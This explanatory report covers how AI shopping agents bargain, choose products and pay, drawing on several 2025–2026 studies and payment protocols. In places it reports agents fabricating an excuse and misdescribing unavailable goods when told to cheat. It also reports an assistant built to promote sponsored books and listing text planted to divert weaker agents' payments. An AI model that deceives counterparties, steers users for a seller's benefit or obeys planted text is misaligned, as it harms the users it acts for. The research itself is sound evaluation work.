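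Nine models played both buyer and seller, against each other and against themselves: o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Each pair bargained over 50 products at five budget levels, for up to 30 rounds. For a grinder with a retail price of $100 and a wholesale cost of $60, the five budgets would be $120, $100, $80, $60 and $48. A buyer with $48 can't cover the seller's cost, so it should end the talks.

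Every model sometimes agreed to a price above its budget. The rate was 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.53% for DeepSeek-V3, between 1.7% and 3% for DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, 4.78% for Qwen2.5-14B, 6.25% for GPT-3.5 and 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B. No model did this when its budget was at or above the retail price. If all five budget levels count equally, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in nearly 20% of cases at the three lower levels. The best bargainer, o3, won the largest discounts as a buyer but still exceeded its budget 2.73% of the time.

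GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and both Qwen models also sometimes paid more than the retail price, mostly when they had the largest budget. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, this often began when the seller asked about the budget early on and the buyer answered. The seller then based its offers on that figure, and the buyer accepted them without objecting. In Ana's case, an agent that reveals its $120 budget might pay $115 for a grinder that any shop sells for $100. Comparing the offer with the retail price would prevent this, but a $120 spending cap would not.

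Other buyers failed to end hopeless talks and kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum, until they reached the 30-round limit. This was most common among weaker models with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B. It wastes the user's computing time, and the user may miss the chance to buy from someone else.

A generous budget also seemed to make buyers bargain less. They tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell within the budget, and the average discount varied by almost nine percentage points across the five budget levels. Part of that gap may be automatic, since a buyer with $80 needs a discount of at least 20% to buy a $100 grinder within budget. But the finding suggests that a user who wants a low price should not set the agent's limit at their full account balance.

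The study also measured what a weaker agent costs its user. When DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, the buyer got an average discount of 6.1%. The discount fell to 3.0% with GPT-3.5 as the buyer and to 5.1% with Qwen2.5-14B, so the user would pay one to three dollars more for a $100 grinder. The seller's model, which a shopper can't choose, mattered far more. Changing the buyer's model against a GPT-3.5 seller moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, while changing the seller's model against a GPT-3.5 buyer moved it by up to 14.9 points.

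These early results come from models that companies have since replaced. The researchers deliberately kept the prompts simple, and they used another model, GPT-4o, to estimate wholesale costs and judge when the two sides had reached a deal. The error rates are therefore a poor guide to today's agents, but the kinds of error are still useful to know because later studies have looked for some of them again.

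### What later tests found about price

Newer agents do bargain, but they still pay more than they need to. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models each ran a simulated shop for a year and negotiated with suppliers. The benchmark scores how much of the bargaining range an agent keeps, and accepting the supplier's first quote scores 0.50. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average, 0.811, and Kimi K2.6 had the lowest, 0.596. If the score rises evenly from 0 at $100 to 1 at $60, the first quote for Ana's grinder would be $80, and Opus would pay about $68 and Kimi about $76.

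In *E-Commerce Bench*, only 73 of 12,060 concluded negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal, and the agent refused in 72 of those. But the agents also started but never returned to 10.9% of their mid-year negotiations. A shopping agent that did this might leave its user waiting for a grinder it had stopped trying to buy.

Strong models get about half the surplus when they buy from other language models. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that o3 captured 44% to 50% of it, whether the buyer's limit was high or low, and Gemini 2.5 Pro captured 42% to 48%. For Ana, a 44% share would mean paying $82.40. Weaker models' results varied more with the price of the item.

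Opening offers can affect the final price. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), buyers of a camera generally paid the most when the seller opened at $550, less when it opened at $520, and the least when the buyer made the first offer. The same paper describes a GPT-4o-mini buyer that offered $480, then lowered its offer to $475 and $450 before buying at $480. A human seller might well have taken offence at the falling offers and left.

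Simple rules can prevent some of these mistakes. The instructions in *TERMS-Bench* (2026) forbid a buyer to lower its offer from one round to the next, accept a price above its limit, or mention the limit in a message. The agent must answer in a fixed format, so a program could check the price rules before an offer goes out. The rule about messages is harder to enforce, because "I might be able to find another twenty" suggests that the buyer can pay more, even though it doesn't mention the limit.

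### How far agents fall short of the best strategy

These tests compare agents with each other or with a fixed price range. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) instead compares agents with a theoretical optimum in 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract. A shop and a manufacturer had to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment within ten rounds, and only the shop knew whether demand would be high or low.

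The optimum is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side chooses its best strategy given its beliefs about the other and revises those beliefs after every offer. For example, a shop that expects high demand has a reason to pretend otherwise, because the manufacturer would ask for more if it knew. The researchers told the agents all the rules and payoffs but not the best strategy.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba reached a deal in 98.9% of the negotiations and achieved 95.4% of the highest possible total profit. But they took about three rounds on average, when the optimum was 1.25. Every extra round reduced the value of a deal in the main experiment, and after counting that loss, the agents got only 66% of the possible value. The delay matters less for shopping, because a few more messages between programs take seconds.

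A more serious error was agreeing to contracts that would lose money, which the agents had instructions to refuse. The three weakest models accepted such a contract or got the other side to accept one in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the three flagships, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. Most of the loss-making contracts came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, neither of which is a reasoning model. In 79% of these contracts, the buyer had overestimated what it would earn from the goods.

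As a buyer, GPT-4o-mini exceeded a stated budget in only 0.36% of cases in Zhu and colleagues' study, but accepted a loss-making contract in 33.9% of cases in Liang and Xu's. The tests differ in several ways, but the most likely reason is that the model could compare the budget directly with the price, while it had to calculate the contract's value from uncertain demand. A user of a weak model should therefore give it an exact limit. If postage and tax affect the total, a program should calculate that limit before bargaining begins.

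The agents also tended towards an even split, whatever their bargaining position. Patience should affect the split, because the side that loses less from delay can wait for a better offer. When the buyer lost much more from delay than the seller, the buyer should have received about 13% of the profit but got 40%. When the seller lost much more, the buyer should have received about 91% but got 71%. Such an agent would get Ana more than her bargaining position justifies when she is in a hurry, but less when the seller is.

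Who got the better deal also depended on which companies made the two models. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got an average of 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Against other companies' models, GPT-5.2 got 43% when it bought from Gemini 3 Pro and 66% when it bought from Qwen3-Max. With those shares, Ana would pay about $83 for the grinder in the first case and $73 in the second.

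Among one company's models, the stronger model got a better deal as the buyer. When the seller was GPT-5.2, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the profit and a buyer using the smaller GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. When the seller was GPT-5-mini, the GPT-5.2 buyer got 52.3% and the GPT-5-mini buyer got 41.9%. Paying for the stronger buyer therefore gained about 3 percentage points against GPT-5.2 and about 10 against GPT-5-mini.

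### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) describes a market for people's real belongings, unlike these simulations, which involved no goods that anybody wanted. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the market in December 2025 with 69 of its San Francisco employees and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions.

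The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Nobody could step in, and no agent asked its user to approve a deal. After the experiment, the employees met to hand over the goods. Each received a gift card for the $100, adjusted for what their agent had bought and sold, so bad purchases cost them something.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. The employees learned which version was real only after answering a survey about all four. The real one was an all-Opus market, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items.

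The mixed markets show how having a weaker agent affects users' results, because users were randomly assigned either Opus or the weaker Haiku. The table gives the average advantage of Opus over Haiku.

| Comparison | Advantage of Opus | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | about 2 more | The two mixed markets |
| Price when selling the same item | $3.64 higher | 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku in the other |
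| Price when selling, allowing for the buyer's model | $2.68 higher | All 782 deals in the four markets |
| Price when buying, allowing for the seller's model | $2.45 lower | All 782 deals in the four markets |

These differences are large for such cheap goods. The median price was $12, so the extra $2.45 a Haiku buyer paid was about a fifth of a typical purchase. Some individual gaps were much wider. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The average gaps may somewhat overstate Opus's advantage in haggling, because the agents chose their own deals and Opus may also have been better at finding good ones.

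The bike sale is also an example of a buyer's agent revealing its limit. Its user, Rowan, had asked it to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, and it said in its public request for a bike that it had up to $100 to spend. The seller's Opus agent suggested $75, Rowan's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. The seller's agent didn't visibly use the $100 figure, but one that did could have asked for $95.

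People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. They were slightly more satisfied with Opus, but the difference could easily be chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, which could also be chance. A study this small could miss a moderate difference in satisfaction. But it makes sense that a buyer who pays $14.50 for something wouldn't know that another agent could have got it for $12.

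Telling an agent to be tough made no measurable difference to the price. Participants' instructions varied: one asked for hard bargaining and low opening offers, while another wanted to seem nice rather than like a haggler. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions paid $0.56 more on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions received about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews.

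The experiment could have missed an effect of instructions, because participants chose their own style, Claude decided which instructions counted as aggressive, and the sample was small. Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra in which people's prompts affected how well their agents did. Liang and Xu found that the patience written into the prompt affected the split far more than the strength of the model did. A user may gain more by telling the agent that there is no hurry than by telling it to be aggressive, though no experiment has compared the two in a shopping market.

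In the best-known purchase, an agent bought a man the exact snowboard he already owned, which he discovered when the participants met to exchange their goods. The agent had judged his taste correctly but didn't know, or didn't take into account, that he had no use for a second one. Even a very good price would have left him with a loss. The agent could have prevented this by asking him before the purchase, but the rules of the experiment didn't allow it.

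Agents also made things up. While arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, an agent said it had replied late because it was busy moving into a new place. The employees went ahead with the visit, and the false excuse did no harm. But a false claim about a bike's condition, made in a user's name, could have led to a dispute.

Most participants said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. Those answers are weak evidence of how the general public would respond. The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents, and they were trading with colleagues they would meet at the handover, so cheating would have been awkward. Every agent was a Claude model, and nobody set out to exploit the others.

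The company has an interest in the results too, since it sells both models and charges more for the stronger one. But it also published its statistical analysis and some unfavorable findings, such as the snowboard and the lack of a clear gain in satisfaction. The price difference between the two models is the most reliable result because assignment was random, while the participants' enthusiasm is the least reliable.

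### What can go wrong after the price is settled

A good price doesn't help a buyer if the item never arrives. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do in a market of strangers, where each agent both buys and sells. They ran three simulated markets of 100 agents each for 30 days, using goods and prices from real eBay listings. They then made copies of each market, switched 20 of the agents in each copy to one of five models, and ran the copies for another week.

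The ordinary instructions required agents to keep personal information private, to hide the most they would pay and any urgency, and to confirm a purchase only after the exchange had actually taken place. The table shows how often the tested agents broke two of these rules that week. Its message columns include attempts to move the conversation or payment off the platform, and requests for or disclosures of personal details.

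| Model | Deals agreed | Attempts to confirm too early | Deals completed too early | Messages about personal details or leaving the platform | Messages that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 380 | 41 | 14 | 285 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 316 | 49 | 25 | 157 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 332 | 42 | 19 | 97 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 206 | 10 | 9 | 62 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 223 | 46 | 21 | 41 | 1 |

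Buyers confirmed receipt too early in 88 of 1,457 deals (about 6%), meaning before the delivery was due or, for in-person sales, before the meeting and without having inspected the item. This is a serious mistake for a buyer, because someone who has confirmed that a parcel arrived will find it hard to complain that it didn't. The rate also depends on which models run the other agents. It was roughly 31% in the original 30-day market, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran all 100 agents, compared with 6% to 7% in the two markets run by OpenAI's models.

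A message asking for personal details counts as successful if the other side supplies them. A message proposing payment outside the platform counts as successful if both sides agree and the deal then moves forward. GPT-5.5 sent the most messages of these two kinds, but none succeeded. GPT-5.4-mini sent about a third as many, and 14 of those succeeded. If Ana's agent gives a stranger her phone number or pays outside the platform, she may lose her privacy and any protection the platform offers.

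These counts combine the agents' actions as buyers and sellers, so they overstate the mistakes of buyers alone. The language model GPT-5 classified the messages and early confirmations. People who checked 200 of its judgments agreed with 94% of them.

Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of a deadline. They told the 20 agents to complete at least two purchases within three days and three sales within five, and to pay no more than 80% of the usual price for that kind of product. Purchases rose from 532 to 879, and the share within the price limit rose from 71% to 95%, so the deadline didn't lead agents to ignore the limit. But because the agents received the deadline and the limit together, the test can't show how a deadline alone would affect prices.

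Purchases had a problem on the seller's side more often with a deadline (19.3%) than without one (13.5%). In these purchases, the seller didn't own the item, had described it as better than it was, or had also promised it to someone else. Nearly all of the affected purchases under the deadline involved an item promised to two buyers. In one case, a GPT-5.4 buyer that needed two purchases matched a seller's price of $61.10 for a phone. The seller had promised the phone to another buyer eight hours earlier and later sold it to that buyer, but the platform recorded both purchases as complete.

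The deadline probably wasn't the only reason for the increase. The same agents were under pressure to sell, and some promised one item to several people, so hurried sellers may have contributed as much as hurried buyers. The increase appeared in only two of the three markets, and it fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Other kinds of carelessness didn't become more common. Deals completed too early fell from 6% to 5%, and messages about personal details or leaving the platform fell from 642 to 507, even though the agents made more deals.

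A buyer's agent may also meet a seller instructed to cheat. When the researchers told the tested agents to cheat as sellers, 33% of the deals they made in that role ended with the platform recording a sale of an item that was unavailable or worse than described, up from 15% under ordinary instructions. One asked $150 for a vacuum cleaner it didn't have, and asked the buyer seven times for a phone number and six times for payment in advance. The buyers' agents hardly became more careful, as they and the sellers still completed 83% of all deals, compared with 86% under ordinary instructions.

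The simulation gave the buyers little chance to protect themselves, though, because an inspection nearly always repeated the listed condition, even if the seller had exaggerated it or no longer had the item. The test measures whether an agent waits and inspects before it confirms, but not whether it would recognise a broken grinder. A person collecting the grinder could plug it in before the agent confirms the sale.

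## Can sellers and platforms steer an agent's choice?

A seller can influence Ana's agent without bargaining with it. Suppose the agent opens a shop's page that lists eight coffee grinders. The shop decides their order and which ones get a badge, and the sellers write the descriptions. The order, badges and descriptions can change which grinder the agent buys, even though they don't affect how well any of the grinders works.

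The agent receives the page as text or as a picture, often with a label on each item, and the model produces an answer such as "buy number 3". An ordinary program could score each grinder on price and rating, and would get the same result whatever order the grinders were listed in. A language model doesn't necessarily work this way, and anything on the page can affect its answer. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) lists earlier findings that language models prefer certain option labels in multiple-choice questions, favour the first answer when they judge a pair, and use the middle of a long text less than its ends.

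Shops often put popular or well-matched products at the top of a page, so favouring the top can be sensible. Researchers have to randomise the order to find out whether an agent favours a position for its own sake.

### A mock shop with random pages

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a mock shop, where each model chose from more than 3,700 pages. The researchers shuffled the products, varied their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and randomly added badges that marked a product as sponsored, scarce or the shop's "Overall Pick".

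They then fitted a statistical model in which each product has a score, U, that adds up the effects of its position, badges, price, rating, reviews and other qualities. The chance that the agent buys product i is

e^(Uᵢ) ÷ (the sum of e^U over all products on the page).

For Claude Sonnet 4, the Overall Pick badge adds 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the odds of a purchase by e^1.06, or about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance of being bought has odds of 1 to 9. The badge raises them to 2.9 to 9, or a chance of about 24%. The same product's chance would rise to 20% with GPT-4.1 and to 43% with Gemini.

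The table shows how much more a seller could charge after each change without losing sales to the agent. The last row is calculated from the study's estimates.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the second row to the first | about 100% | about 100% | 17% |
| Overall Pick badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | about 33% | 67% | about 25% |
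| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |
| Sponsored badge | −8% | −14% | −11% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was about as likely to buy an $80 grinder in the first row of the page as the same grinder at $40 in the second row. A product that Claude bought 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner sold about five times as often in the second or third column of the top row. Placing it in the top left corner instead produced only half that increase. The best position on the page varied by model.

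All three models preferred cheaper products with better ratings and more reviews, as a sensible shopper would. The badge's effect is harder to judge. A real shop may award its badge for good reasons, such as few returns, so an agent that trusts it may do well. In the experiment the badge meant nothing, so its large effect shows how much a shop could gain by awarding it for other reasons.

Agents still favoured certain positions when they received a plain text list without pictures. Claude and GPT-4.1 favoured the first product, and Gemini the third. Telling them to ignore position made little difference. Also telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the Overall Pick badge, though some position effect remained. Users may therefore gain more from stating their priorities than from telling the agent what to ignore.

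The agents also often bought the same few products and never chose some of the others. That isn't bad for Ana if those few are the best. But the agents' top choices sometimes changed sharply when a company updated its model, even though the products were the same, so those choices can't all have been the best for the same request.

Newer models still seem to behave in at least some of these ways. A later poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, who worked on the same study, names Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. They report that the effect of position still differs between models, that a sponsored badge lowers sales and that the shop's own badge raises them, but they don't give the size of these effects.

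More reasoning appears to make an agent harder to steer. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that a product's position in the list affected the final choice mainly when models reasoned with little effort. Some models neglected products in the middle of the list, and more effort reduced this neglect in all of them. A company that pays for the computing may still prefer a low-effort setting for a $20 purchase, and the user may not know which setting it chose.

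The mock shop had no human shoppers for comparison. People also favour the top of a page and products the shop endorses, so these results don't show that Ana would have chosen better herself.

### What a sentence is worth

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* also tested how sellers could respond. The researchers had each agent make 200 purchases from a page of eight products. They then asked a second model to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agent, and told it not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. Finally, they repeated the 200 purchases with the products in the same positions.

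The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The rewrite made no clear difference in three quarters of the product and model pairs. In the rest, the gains were large, such as 21.8 points for a mousepad with GPT-4.1 and 23.6 points for a phone cover with Gemini. The second model's input included how often the agent bought each rival product, which a real seller might not know.

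When a new description raises a seller's share, the shopper may or may not be worse off. If the old description left out that a phone cover supports wireless charging, adding this would help an agent whose user wants that feature. If the new text merely sounds better, the agent has no good reason to change its choice.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how large a price premium a single sentence could offset. They offered a model two pairs of headphones or two coffee machines with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a sentence such as "Only a few left in stock" to one of them. They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26%, to find the premium at which the model chose it only half the time.

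The premiums in six of the tested conditions ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On a $100 coffee machine, one wording would be worth $1.60 to the seller and another $21.40. These differences were hard to see at equal prices, because the model chose the favoured product at least 95% of the time in all six conditions. Results differed among the seven models in the main dataset, and only GPT-4o, which is now old, was tested in every condition.

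One of the largest premiums came from describing the same fact in two ways. One product's listing said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep it, and the other's said that 1 out of 10 returns it. A shopper might reasonably pay more for a machine because 10,000 customers chose it, if that is true, but that reasoning can't explain a premium between two listings that give the same information.

### The first offer to arrive

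In some markets, the agent has to ask sellers for offers instead of choosing from a page. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft simulated such a market in *Magentic Marketplace*. Customers' agents searched for Mexican restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

One customer wanted a plate of crispy flautas from a place with outdoor seating and live music. An order was worth twice the average price of the items if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. If the flautas cost $11 on average, the right order at that price would leave the customer a surplus of $11, and paying the same for flautas from a restaurant without live music would lose the customer $11.

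When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total surplus. The agents did worse when they had to search for businesses themselves.

To test for position bias, the researchers listed three identical businesses in different orders in the search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. This differs from the mock shop results, perhaps because the agents could talk to the businesses before choosing, or because a list of three is easier to compare than a page of eight. The small model Qwen3-4B chose the last business 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

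The order in which offers arrived mattered far more. Every model favoured the first offer, taking it 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it every time in some tests. Even GPT-4.1, which spread its choices the most, took the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third's 13%.

An agent that accepts the first offer saves time and loses nothing if all the offers are equal, but it overpays on average when prices differ. Suppose three sellers quote Ana independent prices for a grinder, each equally likely to be anywhere between $60 and $100. The first quote averages $80 and the lowest of the three averages $70, so an agent that never waits costs her $10 on average. Accepting the first offer also gives sellers a reason to spend money on replying quickly instead of lowering their prices.

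When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total surplus fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses wasn't associated with better results.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list contains more poor matches, so the early offers are more likely to be bad, and the agents accept them anyway. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o was among the models most likely to accept the first offer and yet lost the least. It may have been better at guessing which businesses to contact. The GPT-5 figure comes from its minimal reasoning setting, so it probably understates what the model could do.

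Some businesses in the simulation made false claims about awards or popularity. The claims had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 but brought in extra payments from GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. Text planted in a listing to redirect an agent was more dangerous, and it often diverted all of the weaker models' payments.

### When the shop supplies the agent

Nobody had paid these agents' suppliers to favour a product, but a retailer or advertising business that supplies a shopping agent may earn more from one purchase than from another.

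Suppose grinder A would leave Ana a surplus of $30 and earn the shop $10. Grinder B would leave her $22 and earn the shop $15, because its maker pays for advertising. If the shop's agent buys B instead of A, the shop makes $5 more and Ana is $8 worse off. She probably won't complain, because she is still $22 better off than with no grinder.

Companies have disclosed some of their paid placements. When Amazon began testing ads in its shopping assistant Rufus in 2024, it told advertisers that the assistant might write text to accompany the ads, based on the conversation. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a test of ads in ChatGPT. It said the ads would be labelled and separate from the answers, would not influence the answers, and would appear when a sponsored product was relevant to the conversation.

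The companies defend such ads as relevant, and this defence has some merit, because a good new grinder has few reviews and Ana might never see it without an ad. But relevance only rules out unrelated products. Grinder B is relevant because Ana would be happy to own it, which doesn't show that it suits her better than grinder A.

"Sponsored" labels also protect Ana less when an agent buys for her. A person who sees the label can look further down the page, but if the agent completes the purchase, Ana may see only the receipt. A promise to keep ads separate from answers is harder to apply when the answer is a single purchase.

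In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi and colleagues ran two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an eBook from a real catalogue, using either an AI assistant or a search page. Some of the books were randomly selected to be sponsored. An assistant that actively promoted the sponsored books led substantially more people to choose them than ordinary search placement did, according to a summary of the results in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026).

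The researchers also compared how many people kept their book when they could take $1 instead, and found no significant drop in the group that the assistant had persuaded. This measure is coarse, because someone who ends up with a book worth $4 to them instead of one worth $7 will still keep it. The researchers wrote the assistant's instructions themselves, so the experiments show what an assistant can do but don't establish how any company's assistant behaves.

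An agent could even steer its user by choosing which questions to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* examines this possibility with simulated shoppers. If grinder B is the quietest, an agent that asks Ana about noise but not about cleaning will tend to find that she wants B.

Where shops allow it, an independent agent avoids the supplier's conflict of interest, but the shop still controls the page. In the mock shop, a sponsored badge made agents less likely to choose a product, but a seller who pays for an ad usually also gets a better position. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving to the first row made up for a doubling of the price, and the badge lowered the price a seller could charge by only 8%, so the ad would still be well worth buying. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two effects nearly cancelled out, so a seller could charge only about 4% more.

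### Steered, or simply wrong about the user?

If Ana's agent buys grinder B when A would have suited her better, the page layout may have swayed the agent, or the agent may have misjudged what she wants. An agent that misjudged her wishes will make the same mistake on every version of the page, while one swayed by the layout will choose differently when the page changes, even though the products and Ana's wishes stay the same.

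Anyone with a saved copy of the page can test for this.

1. Run the agent several times on the original page, to see how much its choice varies by chance.
2. Shuffle the products, keeping their prices and descriptions, and run it again. Record both the product it buys and the position it buys from.
3. Restore the original order, then move or remove the badges and labels.
4. Leave the page alone and give the agent a fuller description of what Ana wants.

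If the purchase changes by more than the usual variation in the second or third step, the page is steering the agent. If it changes only in the fourth, the agent misunderstood Ana.

If eight products appear in random order, an agent that ignores position will buy from the top left corner about five times in 40 runs, and rarely more than nine times. Fifteen purchases from that corner would be strong evidence of steering. Suppose the agent buys A in 14 of 20 runs when A is at the top and in 5 of 20 when it is at the bottom, and buys B otherwise. If B leaves Ana $8 worse off than A, moving A from the top to the bottom costs her an average of $3.60 per purchase.

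Tests of an agent's choices must record each product's position. Buecheler and colleagues point out that if an agent always picks the first of two products, and each comes first half the time, it will buy each one half the time. Counting only the purchases would make the agent look indifferent between the products and hide its preference for the first position.

If a shop awards its badge for low return rates, removing the badge in a test takes away useful information, and the agent may be right to change its choice. Rewording a description without changing the facts is a clearer test of whether presentation alone affects the choice.

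An agent's software could also use shuffling to make better purchases. It could show the model the same page with the products in five different orders, then buy the product the model chooses most often. This would reduce the effect of position, but not of badges or persuasive descriptions, and it wouldn't help if the model had misjudged what the user wants.

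## What keeps an agent within its spending limit?

Ana has told her agent to spend no more than $200 on a camera and a flash. If that limit exists only in her instructions, she relies on the model to follow it. The agent's developer can also enforce it with ordinary code, a payment company can set it on the card number the agent uses, and a shop can attach it to her account.

### Four places for a limit

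A written instruction gives the weakest protection, because it relies on the model to catch its own mistakes. In Zhu and colleagues' bargaining tests, every model sometimes exceeded its budget. But an instruction can express requirements that no bank could check, such as "the flash must fit the camera".

Program code can check each order after the model decides to buy and before the payment goes through. It can add tax and delivery, count what Ana has already spent, and refuse an order that would take her total above $200. The check depends on correct figures, so it may approve a $212 order if the agent failed to read the delivery charge. It also has to cover every way of paying, because a model that can type a saved card number into any web page can bypass the check by accident.

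When the payment credential includes a spending limit, the payment company refuses any charge that breaks the rules. The limit holds even if the model has misread Ana's instructions or followed text that a seller planted in a listing. But a payment company that checks only the amount and the payee can't tell whether the flash fits.

A shop that enforces the spending limit can check the basket and hold the order until the user approves it. However, it usually doesn't know what the agent has spent elsewhere. It also learns the user's limit, which it could use to push for a higher price if its prices are negotiable.

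### One purchase with a payment token

OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* includes the spending limit in the payment credential. The spec is part of the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI developed with the payment company Stripe. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) introduced the protocol alongside Instant Checkout, a feature that at first let people in the United States buy single items from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT.

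Suppose the agent finds a camera for $110. With $9 for delivery and 8% tax on both, the total is $128.52.

1. Ana approves the order and pays with a card she has saved in ChatGPT.
2. OpenAI sends the card details to the shop's payment provider, the company that processes its card payments. With them it sends an "allowance", which sets out what the provider may charge. A large shop that stores card numbers itself can receive both directly.
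3. The payment provider issues a token, a code that stands in for the card within those limits, and returns it to OpenAI.
4. OpenAI passes the token to the shop as it completes the order.
5. The shop and its payment provider charge the card as they would for any other order.

The allowance specifies a maximum amount and currency (here, they would be 128.52 and US dollars), a shop (the camera shop), a checkout session (this one) and an expiry time (perhaps 20 minutes from now). The version dated 29 September 2025 allows only single-use tokens.

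The shop therefore can't use the token to charge $140, and a thief who copies it can't spend it at another shop or next week. Each request to the payment provider also carries a unique key, so the provider can recognise the repeat if a slow connection makes OpenAI send the same request twice.

The token does much less to protect Ana from her own agent, because its maximum comes from the order, not from her instructions. In the specification's example, the maximum is the checkout total. If the agent had chosen a $190 camera, the token would have covered $190 plus tax and delivery. If the agent orders the $110 camera again in a new checkout, it gets a new token for another $128.52, and Ana has spent $257.04. Something else has to compare the order with her $200 limit before OpenAI requests the token.

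### Signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, uses mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the user has authorised. Changing "$110" to "$150" in a signed mandate invalidates the signature, so the other parties can detect the change.

The first version of the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published in September 2025, has three kinds of mandate. An intent mandate records what the user wants and on what conditions. A cart mandate lists the exact items and price. A payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

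If Ana is present, she asks for a camera and the agent brings back a cart that the shop has signed. She checks it and adds her own signature, and the payment goes ahead. The signed cart, called a cart mandate, proves that she and the shop agreed to the same camera at the same price.

A user who wants the agent to buy while she is asleep can sign an intent mandate in advance, such as "a working body of this camera model, for no more than $110, by Friday". The agent can then complete a purchase that meets those conditions without asking her again. The mandate has the same weaknesses as any standing order. A camera with a cracked screen might count as "working", and a seller who can read the mandate knows that she will pay up to $110.

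A signature doesn't block a payment by itself, so somebody has to compare the basket with the mandate and refuse to go on if the two don't match. A price limit is easy to check, but a program may not be able to tell from a listing whether a camera works.

An agent should also not be able to reuse one authorisation for a second purchase. According to EMARKETER's *Walmart’s OnePay integrates with Google’s agentic protocol*, OnePay will help Google's agents set "reuse controls" as well as spending limits and rules about shops. Such controls could stop the agent from ordering a second $110 camera, which a price limit alone would allow.

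### Approving every purchase in ChatGPT Wallet

Instant Checkout "flopped", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. One obstacle was its fee of 4% of each sale, which merchants found too expensive, according to Fortune (2026).

On 13 November 2026, OpenAI launched a different system, ChatGPT Wallet. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes it as the first wallet to require a security check for every purchase while hiding the user's card details from the agent. Wallet works through dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, and for now only adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States can use it.

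With ChatGPT Wallet, the user adds a card once. Before each purchase, they see the items, total and chosen card, and approve with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) explains that the payment network (American Express, Mastercard or Visa) then issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. The charge goes to the real card behind it.

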